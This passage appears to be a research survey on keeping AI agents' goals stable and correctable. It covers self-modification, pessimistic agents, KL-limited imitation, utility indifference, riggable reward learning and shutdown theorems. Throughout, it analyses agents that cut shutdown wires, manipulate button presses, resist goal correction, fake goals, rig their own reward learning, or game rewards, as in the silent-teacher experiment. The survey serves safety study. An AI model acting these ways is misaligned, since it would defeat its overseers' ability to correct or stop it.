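Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but did not show that any agent would choose not to change itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this for agents that maximize expected utility and follow updateless decision theory. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

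An agent that chooses its whole policy at once can't do better by modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it. But this agent settles everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that decides about one situation at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other press is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. So it presses red both times and gets $5. It would get $10 if it first rewrote itself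 to press green.

They prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its situation contains no traps of this kind and it meets some further conditions. Each rewrite may fix only one later decision and can't trigger another rewrite. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They call the restrictions on self-modification severe and expect to be able to relax them, but only partly. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, since at any given time it has seen only some of the consequences.

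*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working paper, relaxes the chess-like assumption. Its agent misjudges its later choices at first and learns from experience. Given some extra assumptions about how the agent's decisions in different situations relate, the average advantage it sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. This protects only weakly against a permanent change, since the agent might make one bad rewrite early on and the average would still go to zero. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a weaker requirement, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

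### Tests in place of proofs

An agent that changes itself only with proof forgoes some improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check used in place of proof can recover them all without also letting in bad changes. The result covers any check that always finishes with a yes or a no. Suppose the current program prints 0 and a better program would print 1. A candidate can run the check on its own code, then print 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects an improvement.

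An agent can avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, but in this general setting no check that rules out bad changes can also catch every good one. Randomizing the check does not remove this limit, even if the check may be wrong up to a third of the time, and neither does asking it to find just one improvement in a list of proposals. An agent that rules out bad changes will therefore miss some improvements, even if it does not require formal proof.

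An agent avoids this difficulty if it has a finite list of candidates, runs each for a limited time and judges it by its score in that time. However, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises this time-limited score and lowers the true one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a small risk of error instead. Their system compares each candidate with the current program on fresh test cases and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough. To limit the risk over the system's whole life, they divide a fixed error budget $\delta$ among all the attempts it will ever make, for instance by allowing attempt $k$ an error probability of

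$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These amounts never add up to more than $\delta$, however many attempts there are. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent and the tenth about 0.05 percent. The probability of *ever* adopting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5 percent.

Without such a rule, mistakes are common. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of a program that kept adjusting how it calculated integrals. When the program adopted every change that did well in eight quick comparisons, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one change that brought no improvement.

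To stay safe, the system needs a lot of evidence before it changes itself. Suppose a candidate is right 5 percentage points more often than the current program, and the system should have a 90 percent chance of detecting this. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 9,500 comparisons are enough on the first attempt, 14,700 on the tenth and 20,100 on the hundredth. A gain of 1 point takes 25 times as many, so small improvements soon become impractical to confirm.

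The statistical version also guarantees less than Schmidhuber's. It shows that a change improves a specified score, but doesn't compare the machine's whole future with and without the change. It also prevents the machine from changing the testing procedure, so the machine can't rewrite itself completely.

### Proved gains that destroy learning

A proof protects an agent only against the losses that the proof takes into account. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will *immediately* increase its utility. They show that a series of such changes can leave the agent unable to learn.

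Suppose an agent predicts from the temperature whether a shop will be busy. It has records of ten days and starts with rules that switch from "quiet" to "busy" at a single temperature. The best of these rules fits nine of the days. The tenth was a warm day when the shop was quiet, perhaps because the road was closed. A rule with three switches can fit all ten days, so the agent can prove that allowing such rules will raise its score from 90 to 100 percent. The proof is correct, but after the change the agent expects a quiet shop whenever the temperature is close to that day's. With up to nine switches, it could fit any of the 1,024 possible records of busy and quiet days at those ten temperatures, so a perfect fit would give it no reason to trust its prediction for the eleventh day.

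The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can fit whatever their labels are. Rules with up to nine switches have a VC dimension of 10. Wang and colleagues call a task learnable if some number of examples is enough to find nearly the best available rule, with high probability, wherever the examples come from. They prove that the agent keeps this ability if and only if

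$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G})\le K<\infty$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ contains every rule that the agent could reach through changes it would accept. A limit on each separate stage is not enough. An agent that considers just one rule at a time has a VC dimension of 0 at each stage, but if it can move to any rule at all, there is no limit to what it can fit.

Their proof that an agent will destroy its ability to learn needs the strong assumption that the agent's utility function directly rewards greater flexibility. The shop example suggests why. Once the agent fits all ten days, more flexibility can't improve the fit, so an agent that values only fit can't prove that another change would help until new data arrive. Wang and colleagues add that an agent without this reward can still cross the boundary if nothing limits its flexibility, but they do not show that it must.

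The trouble comes from looking only at immediate gains. A Gödel machine has to prove that a change is better for the rest of its life, so it would have to account for the bad predictions that would follow from changing its rule to fit a road closure. It could do so only if its axioms describe the source of the data well enough. If they don't, it may never find a proof either way, and it will keep its simple rule.

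Wang and colleagues' remedy is to check every change in two ways. The new rules must stay within a fixed set whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and the error rate on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the smallest gain worth having, and $\varepsilon$ allows for chance. Apart from a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

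for $n$ validation examples and a probability $\delta$ that the allowance is too small. With high probability, every change that passes then lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. An agent that starts with an error rate of 30 percent and could at best reach 10 percent will therefore make at most 20 changes if $\tau$ is 1 percentage point.

This agent also turns down real improvements. If the constant is 1, $K$ is 9, $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are 30,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points, so the measured error rate has to fall by 5 points. The agent rejects a change that lowers it by 3 points, although the gain may well be real. With $K$ at 45, the threshold rises to 9 points. If the true pattern is more complicated than the limit allows, the agent can't learn it until it has enough data to justify a higher limit.

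The limit on VC dimension requires the agent's possible beliefs to be simple but doesn't constrain its goal. An agent could lose the ability to learn while its utility function stayed the same. In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent could also become too rigid. It might discard concepts that its current tasks don't require, or give less and less weight to human feedback, while still performing well on familiar tests.

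An agent that can change anything about itself can also change the two checks, and it may have reason to, since they can keep it from gaining higher immediate utility. Wang and colleagues say that either someone has to keep the checks out of the agent's reach, or the agent must show, for every change to them, that the limit on flexibility will still hold afterwards. If its successor were to establish this with its own proofs, the agent would have to trust them and would face the Löbian obstacle again. It could avoid this by requiring a limit that a simple calculation can check.

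## Staying close to trusted past behaviour

An agent that can't prove a new action is safe can still check whether someone it trusts has ever done anything like it. Several theorists have built this kind of caution into agents that also prefer simple explanations. Such agents have the combination Ngo asked about, a simplicity prior and a conserving constraint, but the constraint conserves behaviour rather than a goal. The agent's goal is usually to collect reward, as AIXI's is. The constraint limits how it may do so, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be something the agent's designers would hate.

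### Planning for the worst likely world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability. It works down the list until the models it has taken cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, and ignores the rest. It then chooses the policy whose worst result in any of these models is best:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

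Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent has taken, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value, between 0 and 1, of following policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. AIXI would instead average over all its models. The simplicity prior can provide the models' initial weights.

Suppose the agent runs a pottery kiln and can fire pots in the usual way or at a higher temperature. It has three models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of usual firing | Value of hotter firing |
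|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 (the kiln cracks) |

With $\beta = 0.9$, the agent only needs to consider models A and B, which together cover 0.95 of the probability. The worst result of hotter firing under these models is 0.7, which beats 0.5 for the usual method, so the agent fires hotter. With $\beta = 0.96$, it must also consider C, which lowers the worst result to 0, so it keeps to the usual method. An agent that averaged over the three models would value hotter firing at 0.805, so by that standard the more pessimistic agent gives up 0.305.

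Left alone, the agent would also give this up forever, because usual firing earns the same in all three models and so never produces evidence against C. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, such as an experienced potter, who can choose an action on its behalf. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world. It hands over control if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

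Suppose the agent with $\beta = 0.96$ is sure that the potter would fire hotter, and draws the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2. Under model A, the potter would earn 0.4 more than the agent, so if the agent draws A, it asks with probability 0.2. The probability is 0.1 if it draws B and 0 if it draws C. Overall, the agent asks about one time in six. If the potter then fires hotter and the kiln survives, this refutes C, and the agent starts firing hotter itself.

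Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Both results require the true world and the mentor's real policy to be among the agent's models.

### Respecting precedent

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is anything a program can recognize from the history and the agent's latest action, within set limits on time and memory. For any such event $E$,

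$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true world $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter call this the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. The builders don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognize it when it happens.

The proof uses a false world, $\mu_E$, that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the weight of this world divided by the weight of the true one. Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can change that ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always has $\mu_E$ in its set, so any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will prefer any other action with a positive worst-case value, and will ask the mentor if there is none.

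The simplicity prior determines how pessimistic the agent must be. Adding a test for $E$ to the program for the true world takes roughly as many bits as describing $E$, and each bit halves $c_E$. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and the builders want at most a 1 percent chance that the agent causes the event. Then $1-\beta$ can be at most about one in ten million if $E$ adds 10 bits, and about one in ten billion if it adds 20. The builders can ease this requirement by letting the mentor act for a while first, since this usually raises the weight of the true world.

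An agent's first rewrite of its own goal would be an event of this kind if a recognizable action causes it, as when the chess agent types the command that replaces its utility function. Its first attempt to disable an off switch would be another. The pessimistic agent would probably do neither unless its mentor had done so before. It would avoid them because they are new, just as it avoids harmless and beneficial novelties, and it treats neither its goal nor its off switch as special.

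A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high $\beta$ is. An observer will therefore eventually become 99 percent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

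That moment is itself an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that causes it. The mentor therefore usually makes that choice, in a round when the agent has handed over control. The theorem covers only the last step, so an agent can bring the world one step away from an unprecedented event and leave its mentor to take that step unknowingly.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. An agent whose operator types in its rewards may not know whether its reward is the number typed or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously values seizing the keyboard no more than it would if it were sure its reward was the operator's satisfaction.

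### The price of caution and a later design

The agent gives up exploring on its own and tries new things mainly through its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that any agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. Cohen and Hutter accept a lower standard, the mentor's performance, and prove only that the agent reaches it in the limit. They expect the agent to outperform a human mentor in practice, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real. The agent is computationally intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

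The agent in *Golden Handcuffs* is a simpler successor that maximizes an ordinary average. It is cautious because its prior wrongly allows rewards as low as $-L$, when real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect high rewards in familiar conditions, it believes that anything new could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal.

Suppose $L$ is 99 and the agent earns 0.9 a round. A new scheme would earn 1 a round if it worked and −99 if it failed. The agent would accept the scheme only if it put the chance of failure below 0.1 percent. If it thought the worst possible reward was 0, it would accept the scheme at any chance of failure below 10 percent.

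This agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or lower. It also does so at random, with a probability that starts high and falls to one in ten by round 1,000 and one in a hundred by round 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over $T$ rounds, the number in which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 1 percent of the total. But their bound also grows with the square of $L$, so a more cautious agent may take much longer to catch up. They also prove that the agent, when acting for itself, is never the first to trigger a sufficiently simple event.

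*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) takes a similar approach in a more restricted setting. Its algorithm asks for help only in unfamiliar situations. Over time, the algorithm's average loss and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, provided that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

### A limit on divergence from an imitator

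Developers of language models use a different constraint. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the base policy. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also defines the smallest change of belief. The KL divergence of one policy from another is the average evidence an observer would get, by watching the first act, that it is not the second.

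Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best policy under such a penalty looks like. If $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $r(x)$ the reward for a text $x$, and $\lambda$ the price of divergence, it is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text. The penalty makes the base policy act as a prior, which the reward updates as evidence. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and one text scores 1 point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 22,000 times what it was under the base policy. A text that has zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after the update.

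That last property makes the penalty attractive for safety, but it helps only if the base policy gives dangerous behavior no probability. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that the base policy is only a model of the people its developers trust. Suppose those people never do a certain terrible thing, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. The people's divergence from the model is then only 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

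Cohen and colleagues then ask how much divergence a reward-maximizer needs. Trusted people take the first actions, and a Bayesian imitator $\xi$, which uses the simplicity prior, predicts what they would do next. An agent then tries to maximize a utility function $U$ while its total divergence from $\xi$, over its whole life, stays within a budget. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time after a history $h$. Theorem 1 states that for any value $v$ below the highest achievable one, some policy $\pi$ is worth more than $v$ and has, in bits,

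$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ <\ d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program. $K(U)$ is small if the goal is just to add up rewards. The constant $d$ covers the code for searching through plans. The last term is the length of the number used to decide when to stop the search, which is $v$ multiplied by the probability of the history under $\xi$. A small change to $v$ can often make this number simple. The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

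The proof resembles the one for the pessimistic agent:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Write a longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and predicts that they will follow it.
2. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
3. Before $E$ happens, the two programs predict exactly the same behavior, so no amount of data about the people changes this ratio.
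4. Once $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the people turning into reward-maximizers. An agent that does so itself diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total.

If $\Delta$ is 30, the imitator may give this change a probability of only about one in a billion. But the agent incurs the 30 bits only once, however long it lives, which averages 0.00003 bits per action over a million later actions. It can also choose when to incur them, imitating the base policy perfectly until some simple unprecedented event occurs.

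### Why more data barely helps

The bound does not include the number of actions the imitator has learned from. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The time step alone shows why, because reaching any given step for the first time is an unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, a record of a billion steps doesn't include step $10^{12}$, which is barely more difficult to describe than step $10^{9}$. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

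Limiting total variation distance instead would not solve the problem. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people. When the reward is flawed, those may be the actions that the constraint should prevent. A KL limit at least prevents any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

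### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024 on Mixtral, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (pieces of text). Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). The researchers trained three agents with the larger limit and four with the smaller, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward.

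The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many such replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish mutual silence, which then took very little to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same strategy and only partly succeeded.

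The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

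A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the base policy would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the base policy that models them. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token fell, but silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20.

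The experiment supports the claim that an agent will adopt simple behavior that its base policy can't rule out. It does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are themselves simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Nor does it show that KL penalties are useless. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that a small penalty made training steadier for models that operate graphical interfaces, and made their results on recorded tasks better predict their success on live ones. Such a penalty can still fail to restrain an agent that is much better at finding loopholes.

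### How simplicity undoes the constraint

The pessimistic agent and the KL-limited agent both give weight to hypotheses on which everything changes after some new event. The simplicity prior keeps that weight from being negligible, and past data can't reduce it relative to the weight on the truth. The pessimistic agent takes such a hypothesis as a warning that novelty may be disastrous. But the KL-limited agent can do things people never would while using little of its KL budget, because the imitator has a small doubt about what people might do.

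A simplicity prior can therefore undo a conserving constraint that measures distance from that same prior's predictions. The same problem could arise if an agent tried to keep its goal by staying close to a simplicity-weighted guess about what that goal was. "Pursue the old goal until $E$, then maximize squiggles" would fit all the agent's past behavior and be only a little longer than the old goal, so a constraint that averaged over such guesses would give little protection against the change after $E$. Description length had a similar problem as a measure of distance between goals.

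### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the base policy. They borrow an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which is pessimistic about what people would do. The imitator keeps a set of leading models of its demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones. The imitator gives each action the *lowest* probability that any model in the set gives it:

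$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\ \text{in the set}}\nu(a\mid h)$$

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose it imitates a nurse and has two leading models with equal weights.

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Half dose | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
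| Tenfold dose | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the nurse | – | – | – | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the tenfold dose a probability of 5 percent, so an agent with a budget of 4.4 bits could choose it every time in this situation. If the cautious imitator is the base policy instead, no finite budget would allow this.

If the true demonstrator is always in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. They also prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all rounds, has a finite expected total. The imitator may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, the probability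 could fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which would mean about 200 questions in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in the first million.

They tried the imitator on a toy problem with about half a million possible demonstrators. The imitator stands in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom will leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. In most rounds no client wanted a restaurant, so it asked for help with about 4 percent of the clients' requests. The proved bound is far less informative. It grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$, so with equal initial weights it limits the sum of cubes to roughly $2\times10^{50}$.

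The imitator's guarantees hold only if the true demonstrator is among its models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The imitator is also intractable to compute in general. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same possibility. An agent tied to such an imitator may also have no action within its limit. It then has to ask or do nothing, so someone has to be available to answer.

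An agent that stays close to trusted past behavior may also be unable to use its best ideas. One reader on LessWrong objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The reader would gladly reward an AI for curing malaria, even if no person would have thought of some of the steps. Another reader replied that if the AI can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate what counts as normal behavior there too. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not the best performance an agent could achieve.

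## Agents built to accept changes to their goals

The pessimistic agent in the previous section would probably leave its off switch alone, but only because disabling it would be new. Other theorists want an agent to accept correction because its goal may be wrong. Designers seldom state a complicated goal correctly the first time, and an agent that judges every change by its current goal will protect their mistakes too. Even if it knows they meant to give it a different goal, it has a reason to prevent the correction, perhaps by pretending to have the goal they wanted.

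Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, despite its incentives to resist. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have an ordinary utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five demands:

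1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no incentive to deceive or tamper than penalize it for doing so. They argue that an agent facing a penalty would look for ways around it, as would Omohundro's agent with an aversion to changing itself.

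### Paying an agent to be indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator, so he considered making the AI indifferent to whether it was destroyed.

Suppose a baking robot gets 1 unit of utility for each loaf and expects to bake 10. There is a 40 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button first, in which case it gets only the reward for shutting down. The robot can give up one loaf to either cut the button's wire or behave so alarmingly that the chance of a press rises to 90 percent.

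| Option | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown earns 1 | Value if shutdown earns 20 | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just bake | 40% | 6.4 | 14 | 10 |
| Cut the wire | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm people | 90% | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

With a low reward for shutdown the robot cuts the wire, and with a high one it alarms people. A fixed reward of 10 would work here, but if the robot acquired a second oven and expected 20 loaves, it would cut the wire again. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the reward for every action $a$ by adding a compensating term to $U_S$ after a press:

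$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

The term $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Being pressed and not being pressed then have the same expected value, whatever the agent does first. After a press, $f$ is already fixed, so the agent can only do better by shutting down properly.

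Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance that someone will press the button. Until someone does, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will press the button.

That certainty makes the robot careless about what it builds. Suppose it is designing an oven that will make 10 loaves with a stop circuit and 10.1 without one. Without the circuit, the oven would keep burning after a press, which $U_S$ values at −1,000. The compensation rises to 1,010.1, so the robot still expects 10.1 after a press and leaves the circuit out. It would do this for any gain, however much damage resulted, which violates the fourth demand.

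The agent also has a reason to manage the news by having its button pressed when things go badly. In Soares and colleagues' example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent receives that amount after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of hypothetical reasoning might fix this. They are less hopeful about the oven problem, because the compensation itself causes it.

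### Agents that steer what they learn

Dewey's value learner seems to have less reason to resist changes to its goal, since it expects to learn more about that goal. But its designers may also get the learning rule wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

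*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent may also interfere with its own learning. In the paper's example, a child will adopt the career recommended by the first parent it asks. A banker can earn a reward of 10 and a doctor only 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, even if asking her incurs a penalty of 1, because it ends up with 9 instead of 1. Yet under either career's reward function, the penalty makes asking the mother worse than asking the father.

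Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn. Such an agent may also refuse to learn. In their grid-world example, the agent values two careers, banker and doctor, equally until it asks a parent, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. When it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it can ask its father and fetch a stethoscope for a reward of 0.7, or ask nobody and collect the banker's money for an expected reward of 4.9. It takes the money, which is worth −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

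Making a process unriggable doesn't remove every problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is normally for its own side to win. If it can swap the goals before the toss, each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent would still swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment $\mu$ settle the right reward function $R$, and the agent's history $h$ only provides evidence about those facts:

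$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Designers can give any learning process this form by defining the right answer as what the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, they could tell the agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The agent would then gain nothing by writing its own reward in the envelope.

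However, this requires the designers to decide in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An agent with an uninfluenceable process won't steer its learning, but it still has the usual reasons to resist changes to the learning rule.

### Shared goals and private information

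In the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI wants exactly what a human wants but doesn't know what that is. It can act, shut itself down, or wait and let the human either approve the action or switch it off. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI loses nothing by waiting, because the human will block the action only when it is bad.

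Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files and can tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely. Both players receive the same payoff if the code runs and nothing if it doesn't.

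| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to approve when the version is 2.0 and refuse when it is 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best AI for this human sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it shares the human's goal completely. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, waiting would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI would have no reason to bypass the switch.

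Garber and colleagues prove that an AI which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. When the AI lacks some of the human's information, giving the human more can even make the AI defer less. This does not harm the human in the game, because the AI has the right goal. But an AI with a wrong goal and better information could use the same reasoning to avoid deferring, and deference was supposed to protect people from such an AI.

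### Giving up a complete set of preferences

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about which agents will interfere with their shutdown button, without assuming a utility function like that of Soares and colleagues. In the First Theorem, he shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of what it prefers, and doesn't mind tampering in itself.

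The Second Theorem shows that useful agents will often have such preferences. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in the short life to 2 in the long one, so each long life can tie with at most one short life. Of the 36 pairs of one short life and one long life, at most 6 can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent cares whether it shuts down early.

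Under the Third Theorem, patient agents will also make sacrifices to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. If an agent prefers 0 facts today and 3 tomorrow to 1 on each day, and prefers 1 on each day to 1 today followed by shutdown, then it prefers the first plan to the last, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An agent that prefers shutdown would make a similar sacrifice to cause it. The more patient the agent is, the larger the sacrifice it will accept.

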